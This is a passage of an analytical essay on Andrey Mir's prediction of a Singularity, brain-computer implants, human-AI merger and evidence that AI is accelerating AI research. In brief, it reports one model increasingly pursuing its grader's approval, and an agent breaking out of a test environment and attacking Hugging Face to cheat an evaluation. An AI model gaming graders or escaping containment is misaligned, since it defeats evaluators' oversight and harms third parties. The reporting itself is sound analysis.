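6. So the long extension of people into the world will end in a merger, with the user, the medium and the environment becoming one.

In a passage that Logan quotes, Mir also writes that media "exploded humankind into the world" and that the Singularity will "implode the world into humankind". McLuhan used the same pair of words in 1964, when he wrote that the Western world was imploding after three thousand years of explosion.

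Mir had described something like this merger, in a friendlier form, ten years earlier in *Human as Media* (2014), where he called it the Viral Editor. Each internet user passes on what seems interesting, often with a small change or comment, and together millions of users do the work of a newspaper editor. Mir called the result a distributed being and "a sort of Artificial Intelligence" whose processors are people. His best example came from the summer of 2010, when smoke from forest fires choked Moscow. Bloggers exposed the authorities' staged pictures of firefighters in clean street clothes, and volunteers who had organised online helped put the fires out. The Viral Editor is close to the second of Vinge's four routes, in which a computer network and its users wake up together. Mir later decided that it had reversed into a "Viral Inquisitor" that polices what people say.

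Mir's claim that digital media have reached their limits is the easiest part of his argument to check, and it is shaky. He writes that digital signals now travel faster than signals in the nervous system, and that the speed of people's interactions had never before exceeded their neural capacity. But Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal in 1850 at around 30 metres a second, and by then telegraph lines were carrying messages many thousands of times faster. Mir may mean the number of messages that reach a person, which has risen sharply, but he gives no figure for how many a brain can handle. He also says that nearly all of humankind is now digital, but the International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were still offline.

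The technological imperative also has exceptions. Airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound in 2003 because most travellers preferred a cheap ticket to a short flight. Engineers perfect the qualities that somebody will pay for. People also often choose less immersive media, such as a text instead of a call, and Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality and related products. Mir could fairly answer that immersion also means time, since someone who texts all day is more immersed in media than someone who makes one phone call in the evening.

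The step from immersion to merger is a bigger problem. A person who sees and hears only what a device provides is completely immersed but still separate from the device. For people to become the medium, Mir needs something that joins them to it physically or mentally, and he gives AI that role.

### Fusion, replacement and "singularize or die"

In the 2025 essay, Mir writes that AI already "embodies a part of this merger" because it is "a medium that is the environment to itself". He doesn't explain the phrase there, but it makes most sense as a description of language models, which learn from the digital world and now write a growing share of it. On this reading, AI has already combined the medium with the environment, but not yet with the user.

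Mir says the user could be either humankind or AI itself. In the second case, AI would be what he calls a "self-user", a medium that nobody else operates. The 2024 book's definition of the Singularity, which Gurri quotes, includes the same two possibilities. Under this definition, the Singularity will come when AI "acquires something akin to self-consciousness", either by awakening on its own or by merging with a human will through a "cognitive interface", such as a brain–computer interface.

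Fusion, in which a person provides the will and the AI provides nearly everything else, is only one of the two routes. On the other, the AI develops a will of its own and doesn't need people. Mir says that humans will then have to "singularize or die", meaning join the Singularity or go extinct. He predicts that a second Axial Age will follow, but that it will be "nonhuman". According to Jaspers, human beings became conscious of existence as a whole in the first Axial Age, and in the second something other than a human being would do so.

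Mir leans towards the view that AI will replace humans rather than merge with them. In a line that Kuhns quotes from the 2024 book, he writes that the digital age "may end up" awakening a non-biological intelligence "in the place of humankind". Just before that, he cites Kurzweil's forecast of a millionfold gain in intelligence, but he treats Kurzweil's merger as the less certain possibility. By 2025 he was more definite about the event itself. He asks whether the awakening of language models, or whatever comes after them, will lead to the final reversal, and answers "yes".

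Mir's Singularity requires self-consciousness, unlike the intelligence explosion. An AI that outperformed people at every mental task but had no awareness of itself would be a superintelligence, and Good's explosion could follow, but it would not meet Mir's definition. A much weaker AI would meet that definition if it were properly joined to a person's will. That requirement also makes Mir's Singularity hard to recognise, because a language model trained on human writing can fluently describe an inner life whether or not it has one.

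The threat in "singularize or die" also needs more support. Mir expects extinction because people would become redundant, but redundancy doesn't always lead to extinction. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 21 million around 1915 to roughly 3 million by 1960 because cars and tractors had taken over their work and their owners stopped breeding them. But people don't have owners, and they can keep having children whether or not anyone has a use for them. They would die out only if the AI took the land and energy they live on, or if they stopped wanting children. Yudkowsky argues at length for the first of these, which is his premise about resources, while Mir mostly takes it for granted.

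### Why Mir advises people to accept it

Despite that forecast, Kahn reports that Mir recommends giving in to the process and opening Pandora's box, since somebody will open it anyway. Mir applied this advice to his own writing in *The Digital Reversal*, a book of 1,295 tweets, none longer than 280 characters, which he calls a "tweetise".

The reasoning goes back to an exchange between McLuhan and the poet W. H. Auden, who was proud of not owning a television. McLuhan told him that he suffered the consequences of television without getting to enjoy it. A person can refuse to use a medium but can't avoid living among people it has changed. Mir's consolation is that awareness "brings at least the fun of observation".

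This is a good argument about individuals, but it doesn't show that people are helpless when they act together. In December 2025, Australia began to require social media companies to keep children under 16 off their platforms. The policy may not work, but it is a collective action, unlike the private abstinence McLuhan teased Auden about. Vinge's argument about competition between countries would support Mir's fatalism better than the technological imperative does.

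Mir used to sound less resigned. In 2020 he asked how social media could make moderate views more popular and profitable than extreme ones, and said the answer would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. In the 2024 book he still hoped that understanding orality and literacy would help people deal with the "collateral damage". Logan read that book as "a warning that we must heed", but by 2025 Mir no longer seemed to think people could change course.

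### Levinson's human replay

Paul Levinson, an American media theorist who organised a conference on tetrads with McLuhan in 1978, has a more hopeful theory of where media are going, which he calls human replay. He argues that media develop by recovering the human abilities that earlier media left out, so they become increasingly like face-to-face contact. Speech reaches only as far as a voice carries and vanishes at once. Writing and the telegraph overcame those limits but lost the sound of the voice. People wanted both the reach and the voice, so the telephone replaced the telegraph, and video calls later added the face.

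Mir accepts the pattern and asks McLuhan's fourth question, which is what it reverses into when pushed to its limit. He argues that if media keep becoming more human, they will ultimately be able to function without humans, and human replay will reverse into "human replacement". Levinson, in *A Response to Andrey Mir's "What will be the ultimate form of Human Replay"?*, concedes that this is a proper reversal by McLuhan's rules, because replacement is closely related to replay but very different from it.

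Levinson objects that a medium can reverse into many things. In 1978 he predicted that television would reverse into holography, meaning three-dimensional images sent over long distances. He now says that television also reversed into the internet, which has mattered far more, and that one could add the smartphone, cable and streaming. He offers this as a point about how the method works, but it is also fairly damaging evidence against it. Levinson was one of the people who knew tetrads best, yet when he applied them to television he missed the most important thing that came next, and he added the better answers only after the inventions existed.

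Levinson suggests other things that human replay might reverse into, including people with lifelike extensions built into their bodies. He has a titanium hip and feels no less human for it. This possibility is close to Mir's fusion route, and the two men differ mainly over whether to call the result human. But a hip has no influence on where its owner decides to walk, so it is a weak comparison for the machine Mir describes, which merges with the will.

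People and androids might also live side by side, as books, radio and television do. Old media have survived because enough people went on using them. Western Union ended its telegram service in 2006, after people stopped sending telegrams. If androids made a similar choice about humans, human survival would depend on what the androids wanted. Levinson mentions Isaac Asimov's novels, in which humans share the galaxy with thinking robots. But the alignment problem is largely solved in those stories, because the robots have a built-in law against harming people.

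Mir's 2025 essay partly answers Levinson. Mir expects things to reach new extremes and flip many times before the end, so he can accept that television turned into several things at once. But he still has to explain why all these changes should lead to the same outcome, and his only general reason is that an extension taken as far as it can go must join the user to the environment.

### Gurri's objection to determinism

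Gurri doubts that any argument of this kind could work. He writes that if people could calculate the course of history, they could predict each event, but each prediction would change what they did and so require a new calculation, without end. He sees history as a series of branching paths and thinks it could easily have gone differently.

The endless regress is less of a problem than it looks. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can in principle publish a forecast that remains correct after voters react to it, by allowing for their reaction. Some processes are also too powerful for a prediction to make much difference, and Mir thinks media evolution is one of them. The more serious difficulty is that a forecaster would have to know about inventions that nobody has made yet, as Levinson's holograms illustrate.

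Mir accepts the determinist label and even named his newsletter *Media Determinism*. Its motto, according to Reletter, is "Everything is a media effect". He defends his position by pointing to ecology, where a single factor can change everything else. When 41 wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park, he argues, the vegetation recovered, birds and beavers came back, and even the waterways changed. When China set out to exterminate sparrows in the late 1950s, insects multiplied and destroyed crops, which helped cause a catastrophic famine. In his view, a new medium changes society the way the wolves changed the park.

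The wolf example is less secure than it used to be. In 2024, after a twenty-year experiment, the ecologist N. Thompson Hobbs and colleagues reported that most willows along Yellowstone's streams had not recovered after the wolves returned. The streams had changed while the wolves were away, so bringing the wolves back was not enough to restore what had been there before. The sparrow example is stronger, although the government's grain seizures were also a major cause of the famine.

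Even if both examples are right, they support only part of Mir's claim. They show that a new factor can have huge effects once it is present, but not that its arrival was inevitable. People decided to bring the wolves back, and in 1960 the Chinese government took sparrows off its list of pests. Mir's argument also requires a second kind of determinism, in which nobody can stop people from developing a technology to its limit, and neither example supports that.

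Mir also points out that new media do not turn out as the people who introduce them planned. Printers started with the Bible and soon moved on to heresy and pornography, and television was supposed to educate the masses. But if the people closest to each new medium were so wrong about its effects, a media ecologist like Mir, writing in the 2020s, should also be cautious about predicting the final effect of AI.

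The two friends also disagree about whether there is reason for hope. Gurri believes that people are living between an old world that no longer sustains them and a new one that has not yet been born. Mir does not expect a new world, at least for humans. In *The Digital Reversal*, he writes, "As dear as Martin is to me, dearer still is media ecology", adapting a saying about Aristotle, who supposedly put the truth ahead of his friend Plato.

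### Braga and Logan's case that a Singularity is impossible

A media ecologist need not accept Mir's conclusion. Logan, whose work on the alphabet is the source for much of Mir's historical account, argued against the Singularity seven years before he reviewed Mir's book. He and Adriana Braga, a Brazilian media scholar, made the case in "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes" (2017).

Braga and Logan started from another of McLuhan's tools, the distinction between figure and ground. The figure is what people notice, and the ground is the often overlooked setting that gives it meaning. They argued that believers in the Singularity notice logic and calculation, which computers do well, but overlook everything that surrounds these in a human mind, including curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotion, desire, purpose, values, judgement and humour. They said that computers have none of these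 and so cannot become more intelligent than their makers.

Part of Braga and Logan's case is weaker now that AI systems have settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which nobody does by routine calculation. If that work takes imagination or intuition, machines have some version of them, and if it doesn't, those qualities are less essential to intelligence than Braga and Logan supposed. Purpose is more complicated. In the experiments on o3, the model increasingly pursued its grader's approval, which is a purpose in the sense that matters for predicting what a machine will do. Whether a machine can feel desire or joy is still an open question, but Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments don't depend on the answer.

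Mir's replacement route requires AI to awaken by itself, which it will never do if Braga and Logan are right that no computer can have an inner life. They were less certain by 2019, when they edited a collection of essays for and against the Singularity and wrote that it was too early to reach a conclusion. Logan does not return to the argument in his 2024 review, but he writes there that digital media combined with AI are a real danger to human culture and literacy, which could be true without any Singularity.

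Their objection is much weaker against fusion, because a human partner would bring the qualities on their list. The computer in Mir's merged being would not need to be able to want things, since the person already could.

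## How far people have been joined to machines

Kurzweil's ascension and the fusion route in Mir's account both need a way to join a person to an AI. In the strict sense, people merge with machines when a brain and a computer exchange signals directly in both directions, so fully that the computer's work becomes part of the person's thinking. In the loose sense, people merge with AI when they depend on it for memory, writing and judgment, even if they use it only through a screen.

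By late 2026, somewhat more than a hundred people have had implants that let a computer read signals from their brains, but nobody has merged with a machine in the strict sense. The loose sense fits many people, but it would also fit anyone who depends on a notebook.

### How an implant turns brain signals into words

Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close enough to a neuron can pick up its spikes, and a computer can learn which patterns of spikes go with which intended movements.

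One of the best-documented systems belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. The system works in five steps:

1. The man tries to speak, aloud or silently.
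2. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer takes two measurements from each electrode: the number of spikes and the power of the signal.
3. A neural network turns these measurements into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of American English.
4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice resembling his old one can read them out.

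The researchers built the decoder to pick up words that he tries to say, but implants can also pick up some inner speech. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that words people only say in their heads produce patterns in the motor cortex much like those of attempted speech. They could decode some inner speech that people had not meant to communicate, and concluded that speech implants need safeguards against this. Paradromics (2026), a company whose first long-term participant began speaking through its implant this year, has also found distinct patterns for speech that she only imagined. Both findings bring implants closer to reading thoughts, but only those that people put into words.

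A device can also write to the brain by sending in current that makes neurons fire. This is much more common than reading from it but conveys far less information. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep brain stimulation has helped more than 244,000 patients since 1997. The pulses can calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but they don't convey any information to the patient.

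No implant has yet taught anyone a fact, but more precise stimulation can produce a sense of touch. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received this stimulation over periods of two to ten years. It still worked in the person researchers followed for ten years. Elon Musk's company Neuralink hopes to restore sight in a similar way, but its *Clinical Trials* page still lists that trial as upcoming.

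Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, has an implant that reads signals from his motor cortex and moves a cursor. If he consults a chatbot, he reads its answer off the screen like everyone else. It is therefore misleading for the journalist Ashlee Vance to write, in *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine, that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

### People, speed and durability

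According to *On the Horizon* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, fewer than 70 people had used an implant that reads brain signals by September 2024. *BCI Implant Count* (2026), from the industry tracker BCI Intel, gives about 100 for March 2026, including 21 with Neuralink's device and 10 with one from its rival Synchron. Neuralink alone had passed 30 by late November. If the total is now about 120, one person in 70 million has used such an implant.

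Neuralink also has permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission is not approval of the implant itself.

Doctors thread Synchron's device through the neck into a vein beside the cortex, which avoids open brain surgery. In a trial that Xing and colleagues describe, four people had the device for a year without a blocked vein. GAO mentions a man with ALS who used an implant of this type to send a text message, turn on the lights and feed his dog.

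The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. When the researchers gave him sentences to say, the latest decoder got over 99% of the words right. In his own conversations, the decoder got 53% of sentences completely right, and another 39% were mostly right or corrected by him. In Neuralink's speech trial, one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

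The table compares these speeds with others. The figures for typing with implants come from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) and, for Neuralink, from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The figures for smartphones and conversation come from a review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

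| Way of communicating | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse, used by the man with ALS before his implant | 6 |
| Implant, typing by attempted finger movements | 22 |
| Smartphone typing by people without paralysis | 36 |
| Neuralink implant, typing by imagined finger movements | 40 |
| Speech implant at home, the man with ALS | 56 |
| Neuralink speech trial, one participant | 75 |
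| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

Speech systems have hardly become faster in three years. The same review cites two papers from 2023, one reporting 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and the other 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. Accuracy has improved much more. The 2023 system with the larger vocabulary got nearly one word in four wrong.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which accounts for the number of targets to choose from. Tesla North reports that able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second and that several Neuralink participants have done better. The man with ALS managed 2.9, though his electrodes were in the speech area. When he had to pick from 36 large tiles, he was faster with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, than with his implant. These devices are a huge gain for people who can't move or speak, but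 they would add almost nothing for someone who can do both.

More than 90% of the electrodes on each of one man's four arrays still picked up spikes from neurons 19 months after surgery. Xing and colleagues also describe a woman in the Netherlands who used a different implant at home for almost seven years, until her control of it became unreliable. No one could find a technical cause. For more than three of those years, the implant was her only way to start a conversation.

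The review also covers 14 people in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial. They had six serious device-related problems in 12,203 days of follow-up, or about one for every five and a half years of use. Many people who can't speak would accept that risk, but a healthy person who wanted to think faster would have much less reason to.

### What extra cortex would need

Kurzweil expects billions of nanobots to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, so even one billion nanobots would provide about a million times as many points of contact.

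That may be more than is needed. A better standard is the corpus callosum, the bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. To work as extra cortex, a computer presumably needs a connection of about that size, which is 200,000 times the number of electrodes Neuralink started with. BrainGate's first participant had 96 working electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh had 1,024 twenty years later, a doubling about every six years. At that pace, the number would reach 200 million in the 2120s. To reach it by 2040, the number would have to double every eleven months from 2024.

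The ultrasound company Aleph estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Even that estimate is high. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each electrode would have to follow 860 of them to reach that share, and electrodes of this kind usually pick out a few at most.

A faster version of today's implants would not solve the problem. Paradromics reports on its *Clinical Study* page that its implant exceeded 200 bits a second in tests before the company's first long-term human implant, about twenty times the rate of a person using a mouse. But in 2024 Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act and make deliberate choices at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, speaking or playing a video game. An implant that reads intentions has to wait for the person to form them. Extra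 cortex would have to take part earlier, while the person is still perceiving, remembering and working out what to do, and it would have to write to the brain as well as read from it.

Kurzweil could reply that electrodes are only one technology, and that another will replace them as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. One candidate comes from Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. In its launch post, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, the company proposes to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to use ultrasound, with no implant in brain tissue. But Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* reports that the company expects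 the path from research to products to take decades, which is longer than Kurzweil's schedule allows.

Ultrasound can cover far more of the brain than electrodes can. Aleph has imaged the blood vessels of a living brain through the skull and hopes to record from a million points at once. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million for a similar approach. But Aleph's method detects neural activity by the extra blood it attracts, which takes a few seconds to arrive, and each point would cover thousands of neurons. Such recordings might be enough to tell roughly what someone is looking at, but they are too slow and coarse for a shared train of thought.

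The closest proposal to literal extra cortex is a patent that Neuralink received in November. It describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the brain's surface, where they would grow into the tissue. A camera or electrodes would record their activity and light would stimulate them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Living neurons could form many more connections than wires can, without pushing tissue aside. But the patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

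### Merging without an implant

Altman had a much broader idea of merging before he invested in brain interfaces. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he argued that the merge was already "a few years in", because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He wrote that it could go further through electrodes, or that people could simply become "really close friends with a chatbot".

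Altman also argued that merging was probably the best outcome available, because humans and AI will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant species, and it would be better for them to be on one team. A loose merger wouldn't put them on one team. Someone who relies on a chatbot has no control over its goals, and if those goals turned out to be hostile, the reliance would make the person easier to defeat. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people along. He doubted that the merge had started, and thought the interesting question was which signs would show that it had.

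Researchers have since begun to measure how relying on AI affects people. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This is good evidence that they had handed the work over, but poor evidence of a merger, because if the AI had become part of their minds, they should have felt that the essay was their own and remembered some of it.

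In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School report three experiments, with 1,372 people, on how chatbots affect judgment. Participants solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot secretly set up to be wrong part of the time. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Participants had little at stake, though, and might check more carefully before signing a contract.

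Professionals doing their own jobs may be affected too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous bowel growths. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% after. This suggests the doctors had got worse at working without AI, but the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

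### What would count as a merger

Merger in the strict sense can be tested fairly clearly. Researchers could give the same AI model to two groups of healthy people, one through an implant and the other through an ordinary screen, and see whether the implant group can do things the screen group can't. The evidence would be stronger if someone with an implant could answer questions using facts the machine had sent straight to the brain, without seeing or hearing them. Faster typing or speech would not be enough, because a healthy person can already talk to a chatbot at 160 words a minute. If implants reach the speed of ordinary speech and then stop improving, or if healthy people don't want them, that would count against a strict merger. GAO notes that so far only people with medical needs have them.

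The Polish study tested for the right kind of evidence for the loose sense, which is whether people do worse without AI than they did before they had it. Evidence against would be that people keep their skills, recover them quickly when the AI is gone, or regularly overrule it when it is wrong. But even complete dependence doesn't amount to a merger, since nobody thinks that the many drivers who would be lost without satellite navigation have fused with it.

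Loose merging is easy to find because the definition sets no minimum. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who complains that writing will make people forgetful because they will rely on external marks. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can literally be part of someone's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know. They said his notebook counts because he always has it with him, can look things up easily and trusts its contents without checking. Many people now treat a chatbot much the same way. If that is a merger, people have been merging with their tools for thousands of years without a Singularity.

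Evidence against a loose merger is also hard to find, because people may not notice that it has happened. The writer K Allado-McDowell suggests that an AI agent that watches what someone does and acts for them could create a hybrid self that "may not even be consciously experienced" (Allado-McDowell (2025)). If so, a person's report that they feel separate from their AI is not evidence either way, and only tests of what they can do without it would help.

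## The claim that the Singularity has already begun

Altman wrote in 2017 that people and machines were already merging, and in 2025 he made much the same claim about the Singularity. Elon Musk also said in January 2026 that the Singularity had begun. When they first made this claim about the Singularity, both men still expected AI smarter than every human to come later, so they were using the word to mean a process of acceleration rather than in Vinge's sense. Researchers can at least try to measure such acceleration.

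### What Altman and Musk said

In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI builds better AI, but admitted that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code unaided. In *Past the event horizon?*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025) took Altman's event horizon to be the point when AI begins to improve itself.

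Vinge's Singularity required an intelligence greater than the human, and Altman wrote only that humanity was close to building one. He also dropped the idea that nobody can see past the event. He predicted AI with novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and a 2030s in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman kept only the point of no return from the event horizon metaphor. This fits the physics of a very large black hole, since someone falling in would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon. Similarly, Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine.

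The claim is harder to reconcile with his description of progress as exponential, "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential looks that way from every point on it, so no point can be where the takeoff started. For a takeoff to have begun around 2025, growth must have outpaced the earlier exponential, and the post gives no figures to show that.

Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and named 2026 as its year (Electrek, 2026). On a podcast that month, he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" and described a moment when AI accelerates and surpasses human intelligence (LaPresse, 2026). The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) quotes him at Davos later in January predicting AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027, so his claim was premature by his own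 definition. At the end of the month, he made a softer claim in reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents: "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He added that people were using far less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which measures energy use rather than intelligence.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI could shut it down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Jackson would want to see an AI set its own goals and sustain itself, which requires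 something like the independent will in Mir's definition. Vinge's definition did not mention such a will.

Altman's Singularity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. This version leaves out the end of the human era, the part of Vinge's prediction that made it alarming. It also means each new AI capability could count as another sign that the Singularity has arrived.

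Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of these executives has defined the term, so he tried several definitions and found that none had been met. People can still switch AI systems off, people and AI have not merged, and no machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and settled several other famous problems, but Good's definition covers every other kind of mental work too.

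The claim is most plausible under a weaker definition of the Singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes it as the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution", but notes that humans still choose the research goals and check the results. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity". If AI is speeding up AI research, the rate at which models improve should show some sign of it.

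### Pretraining loss

One such trace appeared on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Loss is the average of −log p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word or word fragment at each step. A model that always gave the correct one a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

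METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after the change than in the three years before it. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between shrank by about 2% a year before the change and by about 14% a year after it. Based on standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, one would have expected a slowdown instead.

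The break is large, but AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Clearing such a backlog would make the line fall steeply for a while and then return to roughly its old slope, whereas a feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

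Other doubts concern the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the gains in between came from later stages of training, especially the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. AI therefore kept improving while the curve was flat between 2023 and 2025, and the steep curve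 in 2026 doesn't by itself mean that overall progress is seven times as fast.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct study of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR interview staff and see internal data on training, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI helped. METR's central estimate was that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the pace from rising further. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

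METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this guess to put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation applied to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. They note that 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own fast-moving scenario from 2025.

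A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study, explained why. The argument of Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has four steps:

1. Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
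2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and output goes with the square root of each, then tripling the output with the same computers takes nine times the work. Doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the work needed to hold the new pace keeps growing. After several months of this, Cotra's rough figure is ten times.
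4. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, say that AI now makes them about twelve times as productive.

The agreement between the last two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but there is no sign that people have got better at judging its effect on their work.

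Cotra's third step also matters for the intelligence explosion. If tenfold faster researchers yield only twofold faster progress, and the gap widens with time, then AI has to keep improving quickly just to maintain that pace. Cotra expects it to do so, and thinks the acceleration could compound extremely rapidly. This is the question Good left open about the size of successive improvements, and one doubling isn't enough evidence to settle it.

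The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's doubling may only reflect the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier. On a public index that combines many tests, OpenAI's models had one speedup, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its rate of improvement about doubled. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models also had one speedup, of similar size, in late 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

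METR's redacted evidence may rule this explanation out. The public evidence doesn't, though it supports METR somewhat more than nostalgebraist's account suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Scores for newer internal models make that harder to believe and raise the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times.

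### Google DeepMind's and Epoch AI's contrary results

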